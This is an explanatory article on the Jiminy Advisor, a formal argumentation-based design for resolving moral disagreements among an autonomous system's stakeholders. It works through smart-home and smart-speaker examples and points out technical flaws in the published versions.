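# Marija Slavkovik's Jiminy Advisor work: moral agreement among stakeholders through norms and argumentation

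## The problem and the 2019 version

The Jiminy Advisor is a formal design for a software component that recommends what an autonomous system should do when its stakeholders, the parties affected by its behaviour, disagree morally. The stakeholders usually include the manufacturer, the users and the law. The name comes from Jiminy Cricket, who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. The work belongs to machine ethics, which studies how machines ought to behave towards people and other machines. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes the design as to some extent "top-down", meaning that it reasons from explicit rules, whereas "bottom-up" systems learn their behaviour from data or by trial and error.

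Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen works on this problem with Beishui Liao of Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and Pere Pardo and Leendert van der Torre of the University of Luxembourg. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre wrote the first version, *Building Jiminy Cricket*. They posted it as a preprint in December 2018 and presented it the next month at the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics and Society (hence "the 2019 paper" from here on). Pardo joined them for the much longer journal article, *The Jiminy Advisor* (2023).

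### Whose morality?

A machine that has to avoid immoral behaviour gets its standards from people, and several groups can claim the right to set them. Regulators decide what is legal where the machine operates. The manufacturer worries about liability and its image. Owners, users and anyone who shares a room with the machine are affected by what it does. Liao and colleagues argue that if one of these parties alone set the standards, the machine would serve that party and underplay the interests of the others. A company could, for instance, build a device that reports every offence its owner commits, but probably few people would buy it. Even one person can want different things in different roles. As a pedestrian, you would like cars to hit a wall and kill their single passenger rather than run over several people on the pavement, but you would probably not want to drive your children to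 school in such a car.

The 2019 paper aims to make every stakeholder's moral instructions count. Designers could merge those instructions by hand before the machine leaves the factory. According to the paper, this can work, though painfully, for machines that simply have their limits built in, but not for machines that have to make moral decisions themselves. An extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor*, by Liao, Pardo and colleagues, adds a more practical reason not to merge them: stakeholders change over a device's lifetime. If the machine keeps each stakeholder's views separate, engineers can add or remove a stakeholder later, and anyone can trace which stakeholder supported which decision.

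The proposed alternative is a "moral council". Neither a manufacturer nor a legislature can keep a person on call for every device on the market, so each stakeholder gets an "avatar", a software stand-in that holds the rules the stakeholder supplied beforehand. In the 2019 design, the council often has nothing to do, because if the stakeholders all agree that an available action is ethical, the machine takes it. The council has to reach a decision only when every option looks unethical or when the stakeholders disagree.

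In both papers, the authors reject voting as a way for the council to decide. Stakeholders may follow different ethical theories, or none, so the authors think a bare "yes" or "no" from each is not enough. They do not say what a vote would get wrong. Presumably the problem is that a vote discards the stakeholders' reasons, some of which may rest on factual mistakes that another party could have corrected. The authors also want every decision to come with an explanation, and a vote count is a poor explanation for someone who never saw what the other stakeholders put in.

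Liao and colleagues also reject a fixed ranking of stakeholders, in which the law would always override the manufacturer's image, for example, or the user's wishes would always override the regulator's guidelines. They point out that the parties may never agree on such a ranking, and compare the stakeholders to sovereign states, none of which stands above the others in international law.

### Arguments that attack one another

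The authors use abstract argumentation instead of votes and ranks. This branch of logic represents a dispute as a graph. Each node is an argument, and an arrow from one node to another means the first argument attacks the second. The method is called "abstract" because it ignores the content of the arguments and uses only the arrows.

Suppose argument A attacks argument B, and B attacks argument C. C is "the alarm has gone off, so call the fire brigade", B is "that alarm is faulty", and A is "a technician replaced it this morning". Nothing attacks A, so we accept it. We reject B because A attacks it. B was the only argument attacking C, so we accept C too.

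For larger graphs one needs definitions, which go back to a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung. Liao and colleagues use them as follows, for a set E of arguments:

- E is **conflict-free** if no member of E attacks another member.
- E **defends** an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of E attacks the attacker.
- E is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and defends all its members, and **complete** if it also contains every argument it defends.
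- A **preferred extension** is a largest complete set, one to which no argument can be added without spoiling completeness for good.
- A **grounded extension** is the smallest complete set.

An extension is a set of arguments that one can accept together. In the chain, {A, C} is the only complete extension, so it is both preferred and grounded. If there are only two arguments and they attack each other, each defends itself by attacking the other. There are then two preferred extensions with one argument in each, while the grounded extension is empty. The grounded extension is the cautious choice. The 2019 paper uses preferred extensions so that the agreement includes as many arguments as possible. There may be several preferred extensions, however, and then another method is needed to choose between them.

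### The teenager and the smart home

The 2019 paper works through one case, in which a family home with cameras and air-quality sensors detects a teenager smoking marijuana in a bedroom. Possession is illegal where the family lives. The house could either do nothing, alert only the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the law. Their rules, together with what the house observes, yield five arguments (the letters start afresh here).

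| Argument | Source | Content | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Family (parents) | Smoking marijuana counts as bad behaviour. The parents should hear of bad behaviour, and once they have, the house should not alert the police. | health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | Law | A minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally, and the police should hear of illegal behaviour. | health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | We should do good to our customers, so we should not report them to the police unless the law requires it. | good to consumers, privacy |
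| D | Family (child) | If the smoking is for a medical purpose, one cannot infer that it is illegal. | none |
| E | The house's own knowledge | The smoking is recreational. | none |

An argument's values are the moral goals that its rules promote. D and E have none because they concern the state of the world and how to classify it.

The case contains three kinds of attack. A and B *rebut* each other because their conclusions conflict, and so do B and C. D *undercuts* B by attacking the inference from smoking to illegality, without disputing the observed smoking. E *undermines* D by attacking its assumption that the purpose is medical.

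Nothing attacks E, so E belongs to every complete set and D to none. That leaves B on one side and A and C on the other, each able to strike back. The two preferred extensions are therefore {B, E}, on which the house calls the police, and {A, C, E}, on which it does not. (The grounded extension is just {E}, which leaves the question of the police untouched.)

Reasons matter here, unlike in a vote. If the house had no evidence of recreational use, nothing would attack D, and D would defeat B. The only preferred extension would then be {A, C, D}, so the police would not be called and there would be no need to compare anybody's values. A vote would go two to one against calling the police whatever the smoking was for.

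With E present, the outcome of the dispute depends on values. The paper assumes this ordering, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health. Each extension has the values of its arguments, so {B, E} has legality and health, and {A, C, E} has the other four plus health. An ordering of single values does not determine how to compare *sets* of values, and the paper considers two ways to do so.

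Under the "democratic" principle, a set V is at least as good as a set W if, for every value in W, V contains some value that ranks at least as high. Legality outranks everything in {A, C, E}, so {B, E} is at least as good as {A, C, E}. The reverse is false because nothing in {A, C, E} ranks as high as legality, so the house calls the police.

Under the "elitist" principle, V is at least as good as W if W contains some value that every member of V equals or outranks. Both sets contain health, which is at the bottom of the ordering, so everything in either set equals or outranks it. Each extension is at least as good as the other, and the result is a tie. (In the December 2018 preprint the elitist inequality stands the wrong way round. Read literally it would make {A, C, E} the sole winner, which is not the result the paper reports.)

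The names "democratic" and "elitist" are a bit misleading. When the values are ranked in a single order, as they are here, the democratic principle compares only the highest value in each set, and the elitist principle only the lowest. Under the democratic principle, four middling values on the family's and manufacturer's side therefore cannot outweigh one at the top. If legality and responsibility swapped places in the ordering, the democratic principle would keep the police out. Because only the law's argument carries legality, ranking legality first amounts, in this case, to ranking the law first, which is uncomfortably close to the fixed ranking of stakeholders that the authors set out to avoid.

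The explanation the house can give also depends on the ordering of values. Part of it cites the attacks between arguments: B stands because B attacks A and C, and E attacks D. But a parent could equally say that A stands because A attacks B, so the explanation also has to cite the ordering, as it does in the paper.

The authors expected certification authorities to supply the ordering when they approve a system for the market, and thought that users might set their own for a system that is not safety-critical. Their example of a less critical system is a smart home, where a family might be free to rank responsibility first and so settle this dispute in its own favour in advance. The authors name the source of the ordering as their first open challenge, and suggest that the stakeholders may need a further layer of argument about the values themselves.

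The second open challenge is how to treat the stakeholders fairly. If the manufacturer and the law have to submit their rules first, and the user writes rules after seeing theirs, the user may gain an unfair advantage. The authors thought social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences, might help.

### What changed by 2023

The journal article keeps the moral council and the graph of arguments but drops values and their ordering. Liao and colleagues instead sort the stakeholders' rules into three types of norm, which determine what counts as what, what is obligatory and what is permitted. An argument's priority now depends on the type of norm behind it. The change also blocks a step in argument A, which goes from "the parents should be alerted" to a rule that applies once they *have been* alerted. The 2023 system does not let one obligation trigger another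 in this way.

The 2019 paper put everything into one framework, while the 2023 article sets out four levels for finding agreement, starting with each stakeholder alone. At the third level, arguments may combine rules from different stakeholders. The marijuana case suggests why this might be useful, since the manufacturer had also supplied the rule "we should obey the law", but none of the five arguments uses it.

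Priorities between stakeholders do appear in the new version, as a last resort and only conditionally. A rule may give the law precedence over the user when there is a danger to society, for example, and the user precedence when there is none. (The authors take these rules, too, as given.)

The 2023 article uses one kind of attack instead of three, the rebuttal, which the authors consider sufficient for conflicts between norms. The child's point about medical use would now have to be a rule with a conflicting conclusion, such as that medical smoking does not count as illegal. Finally, the 2019 paper gave the general idea with few formal details, whereas the 2023 article defines each step and has an appendix of proofs, including a proof that no extension contains two obligations that contradict each other.

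## Turning stakeholders' norms into arguments

In the 2023 article, a stakeholder's avatar is a *normative system*, which has three parts:

- The **language** lists the simple statements that norms can use, such as "the device collects user data", along with their negations.
- The **contraries** of a statement are the other statements that count against it.
- The **norms** are if-then rules of the form φ₁, …, φₙ ⇒ φ. If the conditions φ₁ to φₙ all hold, then φ follows.

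The stakeholders share a language and a set of contraries, but each supplies its own norms. A statement and its negation are always contraries of each other. Other contraries may hold in only one direction, so x can be a contrary of y without y being a contrary of x.

Liao and colleagues chose norms because a norm records what a stakeholder wants in a given situation and leaves out the moral theory behind it. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a company with no ethical theory can each submit the rule "if a device collects user data, it should protect privacy". The norms are public, so the other stakeholders can object to them. Leaving out the theory is slightly at odds with their objection to voting, which also drops a stakeholder's deeper moral reasons. The facts and classifications behind each recommendation remain, and these are probably the easiest part for another party to dispute.

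The disadvantage is that stakeholders have to foresee the situations they care about. Slavkovik and her co-authors reply that legislators do not foresee every danger either, and that engineers can amend the norms offline when a new kind of case arises.

### Three types of norm

The simplest normative system would be a table with a row for every situation and a tick against the recommended decision. Anyone can fill in such a table, but it has to stay small. Larger systems need intermediate concepts, which are defined by *constitutive norms*, rules under which one thing counts as another. Suppose there are five ways to get married and twenty duties that come with marriage. Linking each way directly to each duty takes a hundred rules. Using "married" as an intermediate concept reduces this to twenty-five, five for the ways to get married and twenty for the duties.

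The idea comes from the philosopher John Searle, who stressed that what counts as what depends on the context. A signature counts as agreeing to a contract when it is under the contract's terms, but not when it is on a blank sheet. Observed facts, such as the ink on the page, are *brute facts*. Facts that follow from them by constitutive norms, such as the existence of a contract, are *institutional facts*.

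A *regulative norm* creates an obligation when its conditions hold. A *permissive norm* has the same form but creates a permission that acts as an exception to an obligation. For example, a regulative norm may require a professional to keep a client's secrets, and a permissive norm may allow disclosure if the client is a danger to others.

The legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin pointed out in 1986 that when there are several authorities, a permission is more than the absence of a prohibition. If a higher authority permits something, a lower one can no longer prohibit it, but the lower authority could still prohibit it if the higher one simply had no rule about it.

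### The smart speaker

The article's running example is a smart speaker that listens in on a household and stores what it hears. The speaker has four brute facts to go on, which all stakeholders accept:

- The manufacturer made the speaker.
- The speaker collects user data.
- The data indicate a potential critical danger to society, such as an event in which many people would die.
- The manufacturer is a registered company in Norway.

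Treating the danger as a brute fact is a simplification. Slavkovik and her coauthors note that whether something legally counts as a threat is an institutional fact, which the stakeholders could debate.

The stakeholders are the law (L), the human user (H) and the manufacturer (M), and each supplies two norms. The GDPR is the European Union's data protection regulation.

| Stakeholder | If | Then | Type |
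|---|---|---|---|
| L | the manufacturer made the device | comply with the law | regulative |
| L | the manufacturer does business legally in Norway | comply with the GDPR | regulative |
| H | the device collects user data | protect privacy | regulative |
| H | the device finds a threat | report the threat | regulative |
| M | the device finds a threat | collect data without permission | regulative |
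| M | the manufacturer is registered in Norway | this counts as doing business legally in Norway | constitutive |

A situation is *morally sensitive* if the known facts satisfy all the conditions of at least one regulative or constitutive norm. Otherwise, the device follows its ordinary program without consulting the Jiminy. This is meant to be a quick test, but it screens out nothing here because the first norm applies to any device the manufacturer has made.

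The contraries are as follows, leaving out plain negations.

| Statement | What counts against it |
|---|---|
| comply with the law | protect privacy; collect data without permission |
| protect privacy | comply with the law; collect data without permission |
| report the threat | protect privacy |
| comply with the GDPR | collect data without permission |
| collect data without permission | comply with the GDPR; protect privacy |

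Two of these contraries apply in only one direction. Protecting privacy counts against reporting the threat, and collecting data without permission counts against complying with the law, but neither holds in reverse. The authors base the table on what the statements mean, but give no reason for these directions. It is also odd that complying with the law and protecting privacy are contraries, since the GDPR is a law that protects privacy. The table is best read as a stipulation that makes the example work.

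### From norms to arguments

*Detachment* is the procedure for drawing conclusions from norms. Start with the brute facts and apply the constitutive norms over and over until they produce no new institutional facts. Then apply the regulative and permissive norms once to all the facts, brute and institutional, and stop. (Read literally, the article's formula discards the brute facts before the regulative norms apply, but its examples keep them.)

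An argument is a record of one such derivation. The authors take this notion from Pigozzi and van der Torre (2018), in *Arguing About Constitutive and Regulative Norms*, which used the regulations of an imaginary university as its example. For the smart speaker, the stakeholders' separate norms yield five arguments, besides the brute facts themselves:

- **A1** (L): The manufacturer made the speaker, so it should comply with the law.
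- **A2** (H): The speaker collects user data, so it should protect privacy.
- **A3** (H): The speaker has found a threat, so it should report the threat.
- **A4** (M): The manufacturer is registered in Norway, which counts as doing business legally there.
- **A5** (M): The speaker has found a threat, so it should collect data without permission.

The six norms produce only five arguments, because the law's GDPR norm produces none. That norm applies if the manufacturer does business legally in Norway, which is not among the brute facts. Only the manufacturer's constitutive norm can establish it, and the manufacturer has no norm about the GDPR, so neither party alone can argue for complying with the GDPR. The gap is a little contrived, since one would expect the law itself to define what counts as doing business legally, but it provides a reason to pool the stakeholders' norms later on.

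Detachment leaves out three kinds of inference that may look harmless. One is reasoning by cases. Suppose radios are forbidden in the park and in the classroom, and you know you are in one or the other. You would conclude that you may not use your radio, but the Jiminy would not draw that conclusion. The authors leave out reasoning by cases because it makes inference more complicated and slower to compute.

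They also do not let one obligation trigger another. Pigozzi and van der Torre borrow an example from the philosopher John Broome: you ought to exercise hard every day, and if you do, you ought to eat heartily. It does not follow that you ought to eat heartily, since you might not exercise. Logics that allow this step lead to well-known paradoxes and need more computation.

But the step seems right in some cases. In a puzzle by Roderick Chisholm, a man ought to help his neighbours tomorrow and, if he is going to, ought to tell them today that he is coming. Surely he ought to tell them, but under the Jiminy's rules that duty arises only once it is known that he will go.

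Finally, constitutive norms do not apply to the content of an obligation. If the manufacturer were not yet registered in Norway but had a duty to register, we should not infer from the duty that it was already doing business there legally. The paper calls this "institutional wishful thinking". We also should not use a constitutive norm to derive a further duty. At the imaginary university, an accepted applicant ought to pay the fee, and paying the fee counts as being self-funding, but it does not follow that the applicant ought to be self-funding, because they may have a grant.

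### Priority and defeat

In the 2023 version, an argument A attacks an argument B if A's conclusion is a contrary of B's conclusion or of any intermediate step in B. Whether the attack takes effect, and so becomes a *defeat*, depends on the types of argument involved:

- Brute facts outrank institutional facts and obligations.
- Institutional facts outrank obligations.
- Permissions outrank obligations.
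- Two brute facts, two institutional facts or two obligations rank equally.

Facts have to outrank obligations, because otherwise the machine could conclude that something is so because it ought to be. Suppose a component of the speaker counts as planned obsolescence and, under one norm, companies making such devices should not be doing business legally in Norway. This obligation conflicts with the institutional fact that the manufacturer *is* doing business legally there. The fact takes priority, so the obligation is discarded. The machine cannot fulfil the obligation right away, so it doesn't help decide what to do now, though one could say it still has force.

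Permissions outrank obligations because they encode exceptions. They are not ranked against facts or one another, since no real conflict can arise between a permission and a fact or between two permissions. For example, Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that a door may be permitted to be open and also permitted to be closed.

An attack becomes a *direct defeat* if the attacker ranks at least as high as the step it attacks. If the attacker ranks lower, its attack fails. Some contraries run only one way. For example, collecting data without permission counts against complying with the law, so A5 attacks A1, but A1 does not attack A5. Both are obligations of equal rank, so A5 defeats A1. If A1 ranked higher, which can happen once the Jiminy starts ranking stakeholders, A5's attack would fail. Because A1 does not attack A5, the machine could then accept both obligations although they clash.

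Under *reverse defeat*, when a lower-ranked argument attacks a higher-ranked one, the higher-ranked argument defeats the lower-ranked one and every argument built on it.

The law's arguments don't conflict with each other, and neither do the manufacturer's, so the law accepts A1 and the manufacturer accepts A4 and A5. Among the user's arguments, A2 (protect privacy) attacks A3 (report the threat). The two rank equally and A3 cannot attack A2 in return, so the only preferred extension, leaving out the brute facts, is {A2}. The user's avatar therefore doesn't accept A3, even though A3 comes from a norm the user supplied about reporting grave dangers to society.

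This outcome depends on the direction of one entry in the shared table of contraries. If reporting the threat also counted against protecting privacy, A2 and A3 would defeat each other and the user would have two preferred extensions, one for privacy and one for reporting. The user might well be surprised that the table settled the matter, since nothing in the user's two norms puts privacy first. Other stakeholders can scrutinise a norm and trace it to whoever supplied it, but the authors do not assign the table of contraries to anyone.

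### Moral dilemmas and normative conflicts

*The Jiminy Advisor* does not define a moral dilemma as any case where two applicable norms demand incompatible things, because a third norm may resolve the conflict. For example, if one norm requires alerting the police and another forbids it, a permission not to alert them makes an exception to the first, so there is no dilemma.

They therefore define a *moral dilemma* as two obligations, one a contrary of the other, that are each accepted in some extension. The extensions may belong to one stakeholder or to different ones. Both obligations must also be on a list of decisions the device is considering. Designers can shorten this list for a device that has to act fast.

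A *normative conflict* is a clash between accepted institutional facts. Suppose the speaker records a discussion that one stakeholder considers blasphemy and another does not. They disagree about how to classify the discussion, but not yet about what to do. If the first stakeholder also has a norm that blasphemy should be reported to the police, and the second has one that harmless talk should stay private, the normative conflict leads to a moral dilemma. The stakeholders could then resolve the dilemma by settling whether the discussion was blasphemous.

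Other dilemmas arise without any disagreement about the situation. Pigozzi and van der Torre give an example in which a university requires applicants to send a certified copy of their passport and Chinese law forbids making one. A Chinese applicant faces incompatible obligations, even though everyone agrees that the applicant is both a prospective student and a Chinese citizen. The smart speaker dilemma is also of this kind, because its only institutional fact is undisputed.

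The Jiminy looks only for moral dilemmas. Each extension contains a consistent set of institutional facts. These facts may differ between extensions, but the Jiminy does not try to resolve the difference unless it makes obligations conflict.

### What the authors prove

The main consistency result is that the accepted brute facts, institutional facts and obligations are consistent with one another in any complete, preferred, grounded or stable extension. A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set of arguments that defeats every argument outside it. The Jiminy therefore never recommends an obligation that contradicts the facts it accepts.

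To prove this, suppose an extension contained two such arguments with clashing conclusions, so that one attacked the other. If the attacker ranked at least as high as its target, there would be a direct defeat, and if it ranked lower, a reverse defeat. Either way, one member of the extension would defeat another, which conflict-freeness rules out. Each accepted permission is also consistent with the accepted obligations, though two accepted permissions may contradict each other, as in the door example.

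Inconsistent norms can also be handled more directly, by keeping as many as possible without contradiction. A further result is that each stable extension has exactly the same conclusions as one of these maximal consistent sets of norms. Other kinds of extension may have fewer conclusions, but their conclusions are always among those of such a set.

A maximal consistent set of norms need not correspond to a stable extension. The user's two norms give two such sets, one with the privacy norm and one with the reporting norm, but only the first corresponds to a stable extension. The reporting norm drops out because extensions must defend their members. The authors show that both sets would survive if extensions only had to be conflict-free and as large as possible.

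For each stakeholder in the smart-speaker example, the preferred, grounded and stable extensions coincide. In general they differ, and the choice has a large effect on what the machine hears from the Jiminy:

- **Preferred** extensions, which the authors use here as in the 2019 paper, can leave the Jiminy with a tie to break.
- **The grounded** extension is unique and quick to compute, but it often contains no obligations.
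- **Stable** extensions give a solid justification for what they accept, since they defeat everything else, but there may not be any.

Three obligations that defeat one another in a circle are enough to rule out a stable extension. One-way contraries make such circles possible even among obligations of equal rank. Preferred extensions still exist, but if nothing outside the circle defeats any of the three obligations, they contain none of them, so the machine still gets no advice on those obligations.

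## Four levels of seeking agreement

The Jiminy checks for moral dilemmas at up to four levels. At level 1, each stakeholder's avatar reasons alone. At level 2, arguments from different stakeholders can defeat one another. At level 3, a single argument may combine norms from several stakeholders, and at level 4 the Jiminy adds norms of its own that rank the stakeholders. If the Jiminy finds no dilemma at a level, it can stop and recommend the obligations it has found.

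The smart speaker has to go through all four levels. The table lists the obligations in each preferred extension and the number of clashes (moral dilemmas) between them.

| Level | Obligations in each extension | Clashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law: comply with the law. User: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data without permission. | 3 |
| 2 | Either collect data without permission and report the threat, or protect privacy. | 2 |
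| 3 | Either comply with the law, report the threat and comply with the GDPR; or collect data without permission and report the threat; or protect privacy and comply with the GDPR. | 5 |
| 4 | Comply with the law, report the threat and comply with the GDPR. | 0 |

### Level 1: separate stakeholders

Each avatar accepts one obligation, and all three obligations clash with each other. Protecting privacy would also clash with reporting the threat, but the user's avatar has already dropped the argument for reporting.

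Level 1 is enough in easy cases. Liao and colleagues imagine a smart building that runs a hospital and detects smoke. It could sound the fire alarm or alert the nurses' station. If every stakeholder's norms recommend the alarm, the building sounds it.

### Level 2: shared arguments

At level 2 the Jiminy puts the five arguments into one graph, which contains these defeats:

- A1 (comply with the law) and A2 (protect privacy) defeat each other.
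- A2 and A5 (collect data without permission) defeat each other.
- A5 defeats A1, but A1 does not defeat A5.
- A2 defeats A3 (report the threat), as it did within the user's avatar.

The preferred extensions are {A3, A4, A5} and {A2, A4}, where A4 is the undisputed point that the manufacturer does business legally in Norway. Neither contains A1. An extension could include A1 only if it also included another argument that defeats A5. Only A2 defeats A5, and A1 and A2 cannot be in the same extension. "Comply with the law" is therefore excluded, although nobody has ranked the law below any other stakeholder.

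This removes two of the clashes from level 1, but the clash between privacy and data collection remains and a new one appears. A5 protects A3 by defeating A2, so the user's wish to report the threat returns in one extension and clashes with the user's wish for privacy in the other.

The authors explain that A2 and A5 defeat each other, but the article's summary of the defeats mistakenly omits A2's defeat of A5. If the summary were read literally, nothing would defeat A5, so Level 2 would have a single extension, and the speaker would collect data without permission and report the threat. The authors' two extensions require the missing defeat. An earlier manuscript by Liao and colleagues has the same omission, but a later restatement of the example by Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, lists the conflict as mutual.

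### Level 3: pooled norms

At level 3, the manufacturer's constitutive norm can trigger the law's GDPR norm, which produces a sixth argument:

- **A6** (L and M): The manufacturer is registered in Norway, which counts as doing business legally there, so the speaker should comply with the GDPR.

A6 and A5 defeat each other, and A6 does not conflict with A1. A6 can therefore defend A1 against A5, which no compatible argument could do at level 2. The three preferred extensions are {A1, A3, A4, A6}, {A3, A4, A5} and {A2, A4, A6}.

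All three clashes from level 1 are now present, along with the one between privacy and reporting and a new one between the GDPR and data collection. The table of contraries allows no other clashes between the speaker's five possible obligations. Pooling norms keeps every argument and defeat from level 2, and new arguments can defend ones that were previously rejected. The result is fairer to the law, which had no obligation left in either extension at level 2, but it doesn't help the speaker decide.

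Liao and colleagues also give a variant in which pooling the norms resolves the conflict. They replace the law's GDPR norm with one that permits the speaker to refrain from protecting privacy if the manufacturer does business legally in Norway. The results at levels 1 and 2 don't change, because the permission depends on the manufacturer's constitutive norm. At level 3, the two norms together produce a permission argument, P. They write that P defeats both A2 and A5, leaving one extension, in which the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat.

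P defeats A2, since permissions outrank obligations, but its defeat of A5 does not follow from the listed contraries. The statements that count against collecting data without permission are "comply with the GDPR" and "protect privacy", and a permission *not* to protect privacy is neither. Without that defeat, no argument against A5 remains once P has removed A2, and A5 then defeats A1. There is still only one extension, but now the speaker should collect data without permission and report the threat. This is arguably the more natural outcome, since collecting data without permission is one way of not protecting privacy.

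One reading does rescue the authors' result. They write the content of the permission as "−d2", their notation for any statement that is a mutual contrary of protecting privacy, and "comply with the law" is such a statement. If P permits the speaker to comply with the law, A5 attacks P from a lower rank, so P defeats A5 by reverse defeat. In words, however, the authors describe P as a permission not to protect privacy. (They do not list the contraries of negated statements in full, so an unlisted entry could also supply the defeat.)

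### Level 4: ranking the stakeholders

At level 4 the Jiminy adds its *stakeholder selection norms*. They have conditions like other norms, but their conclusions are rankings. The smart speaker example has three:

- If the speaker collects user data, the law outranks the manufacturer.
- If the speaker has found a threat, the law outranks the user.
- If there is no threat, the user outranks the law.

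Rankings are transitive, so if the user outranks the law and the law outranks the manufacturer, the user outranks the manufacturer. A ranking and its reverse are contraries.

The rankings change priorities only between arguments of the same type, so a favoured stakeholder's obligation still cannot override a fact. Argument A outranks argument B if A uses norms from at least one stakeholder whose norms B does not use, and every stakeholder found only in A outranks every stakeholder found only in B. The Jiminy then recalculates the defeats.

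When the speaker has found a threat, this makes three differences. First, A2's attack on A1 now fails, so the law's argument defeats the user's privacy argument. Second, A5 still attacks A1 but from a lower rank, so by reverse defeat A1 now defeats A5. Third, A5 no longer defeats A6. Nothing now defeats A1 or A6. Together they eliminate A2 and A5, and A3 is accepted because A2 was its only opponent. The speaker should therefore comply with the law, report the threat and comply with the GDPR.

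The Jiminy needs the rankings to determine which arguments to accept, but the rankings are themselves conclusions of arguments. The solution to this circularity comes from Brewka's *Reasoning About Priorities in Default Logic* (1994), which first builds the extensions and then discards any that cannot be rebuilt under the priorities they contain. For the speaker, each of the three extensions from level 3 gains the two ranking arguments that apply. All three sets then contain the same rankings and so lead to the same revised defeats. Only the first, with A1, A3, A4 and A6, is an extension under those defeats and therefore *compatible* with its own priorities.

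Brewka's test requires a set to be an extension both before and after the revision. Liao and colleagues require only that it be one after the revision, because Brewka's test can leave the speaker with no advice. Suppose the law had no GDPR norm. The extensions before the revision would then be the two from level 2, neither of which contains A1. The only extension after the revision would contain A1, A3 and A4, so no set would pass Brewka's test.

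A further condition is meant to stop a stakeholder from promoting itself. For example, the law's avatar might classify an incident as an emergency while the user's avatar classifies it as a prank, and a selection norm might give the law priority in emergencies. The law could then use its own classification to gain the priority that makes that classification prevail. To prevent this, the facts and rankings must form an extension among themselves before the rankings take effect. This works in the paper's example, where the rival classification counts against the self-serving one but the self-serving one doesn't count against its rival. If each counts against the other, as "emergency" and "not an emergency" would, there are two such extensions at the start, and both the self-serving classification and its rival pass both tests.

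### Why the speaker reports the threat

The user supplied the norm about reporting threats, and the Jiminy ranked the user below the law. The law has no norm about reporting, but its argument defeats the user's argument for privacy, so the user's argument for reporting survives.

This is clear if the law's general norm about legal compliance is removed. A6 still eliminates A5, but nothing defeats A2, so A2 stands and defeats A3. The speaker would protect privacy, comply with the GDPR and keep quiet about an event in which many people might die. The selection norm that puts the law first when there is a threat would still apply, but there would be no argument from the law to rank above the user's. It is hard to see this as the law's expertise resolving a question about public danger.

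The example also has a selection norm for when the speaker knows that there is no threat. The paper does not work through this case, so the calculation here applies its definitions, keeping the other three facts the same. The arguments for reporting and for collecting data without permission both need a threat, so neither exists. Levels 1 to 3 leave one clash, between A1 and A2, and pooling the norms at level 3 adds A6 to both sides. At level 4 the user outranks the law, so A2 defeats A1 without being defeated in return. Nothing attacks A6. The only extension is {A2, A4, A6}, plus the ranking arguments, so the speaker should protect privacy and comply with the GDPR.

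The odd entry that makes legal compliance and privacy contraries again removes "comply with the law", even though the speaker must comply with one particular law. The selection norm also requires "there is no threat" to be among the speaker's known facts. If the speaker merely has no evidence of a threat, neither ranking between the user and the law applies, and level 4 does not resolve the clash.

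### A flaw in the priority rule

As printed, the rule for comparing arguments can favour one side even when no selection norm does. A6 draws on the law and the manufacturer, while A5 draws on the manufacturer alone. The rule requires the law to outrank every stakeholder found only in A5, which holds automatically because there are none. A6 therefore outranks A5 under any selection norms, even one that places the manufacturer above the law.

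Even with no selection norms, A5 can no longer defeat A6 at level 4, and the extension in which the speaker collects data without permission disappears. One would expect all three extensions from level 3 to remain. One could argue that an argument with broader backing should win, but the authors do not propose this, and it would reward a stakeholder for working someone else's norm into its argument. The earlier manuscript has the same rule, so the rule is probably not a printing error. It does not affect the result for the smart speaker, where A1 defeats A5 anyway.

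### What counts as a recommendation

If a level has no dilemma, the Jiminy recommends every obligation that appears in *at least one* extension at that level. Liao and colleagues specify in their extended abstract that the Jiminy passes along only the facts and permissions that appear in *all* the extensions.

Several extensions can exist without a dilemma, and the recommendation may then combine duties that rest on incompatible views of the situation. Suppose a stranger comes to the door. One stakeholder classifies the stranger as a guest and has a norm that the house should let guests in. Another classifies the stranger as an intruder and has a norm that the house should call the police about intruders. "Guest" and "intruder" are contraries, so there are two extensions. If nobody has listed "let the stranger in" and "call the police" as contraries, there is no dilemma, and the recommendation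 is to do both. The consistency result does not exclude this, because it applies to each extension separately, not to their union.

Acting on both views may sometimes be sensible. A house that cannot tell whether a crash was a fall or a burglary might reasonably call both an ambulance and the police. But the definition also has the house act on both views of the stranger at the door, and the facts accompanying the recommendation would include neither classification.

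The different treatment of permissions can also affect the outcome. Suppose a professional may break confidentiality if a client is a danger to others, and stakeholders disagree about whether the client is one. The duty of confidentiality then appears in one extension and the permission to break it in the other. A duty and a permission are not two contrary obligations, so there is no dilemma, and the Jiminy recommends confidentiality. Any stakeholder can therefore keep the duty in force by disputing the grounds for an exception.

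If dilemmas persist at level 4, the Jiminy can leave the machine free to choose among its available actions, or it can select as many extensions as possible that do not clash and recommend their obligations. Slavkovik and her co-authors describe the second option as more constructive but also more biased, since there may be more than one such selection and they give no general rule for choosing. The extended abstract adds a third option, in which the designers specify a default for each kind of situation, since they know in advance which kinds the Jiminy will handle.

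### When to stop

"The Jiminy Advisor" suggests different stopping rules for different uses. A self-driving car has little time to decide, and each level can greatly increase the number of sets of arguments to consider. The Jiminy could therefore start at level 1 and improve its recommendation level by level until a deadline. For sensitive applications, the stakeholders might agree to accept the first level without a dilemma. The Jiminy would then rank the stakeholders only if it had to, and would combine one stakeholder's norms with another's judgments only if levels 1 and 2 had failed. In general, though, Slavkovik and her co-authors expect higher levels to give better recommendations and fuller explanations.

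The smart speaker example does not show steady improvement from level to level. Levels 1 to 3 all contain dilemmas, so if the deadline came before level 4 finished, the speaker would have no recommendation, and the time spent on level 3 would only have added clashes.

Stopping early can also reverse the advice. Suppose the speaker has found a threat but the user has supplied no norms, so only the norms of the law and the manufacturer apply. At level 1, complying with the law conflicts with collecting data without permission. At level 2, A5 defeats A1 and nothing defeats A5, so there is no dilemma, and if Jiminy stops here, its advice is to collect data without permission. If it continues, A6 appears at level 3 and the conflict returns. At level 4, the law outranks the manufacturer, so the speaker should comply with the law and the GDPR.

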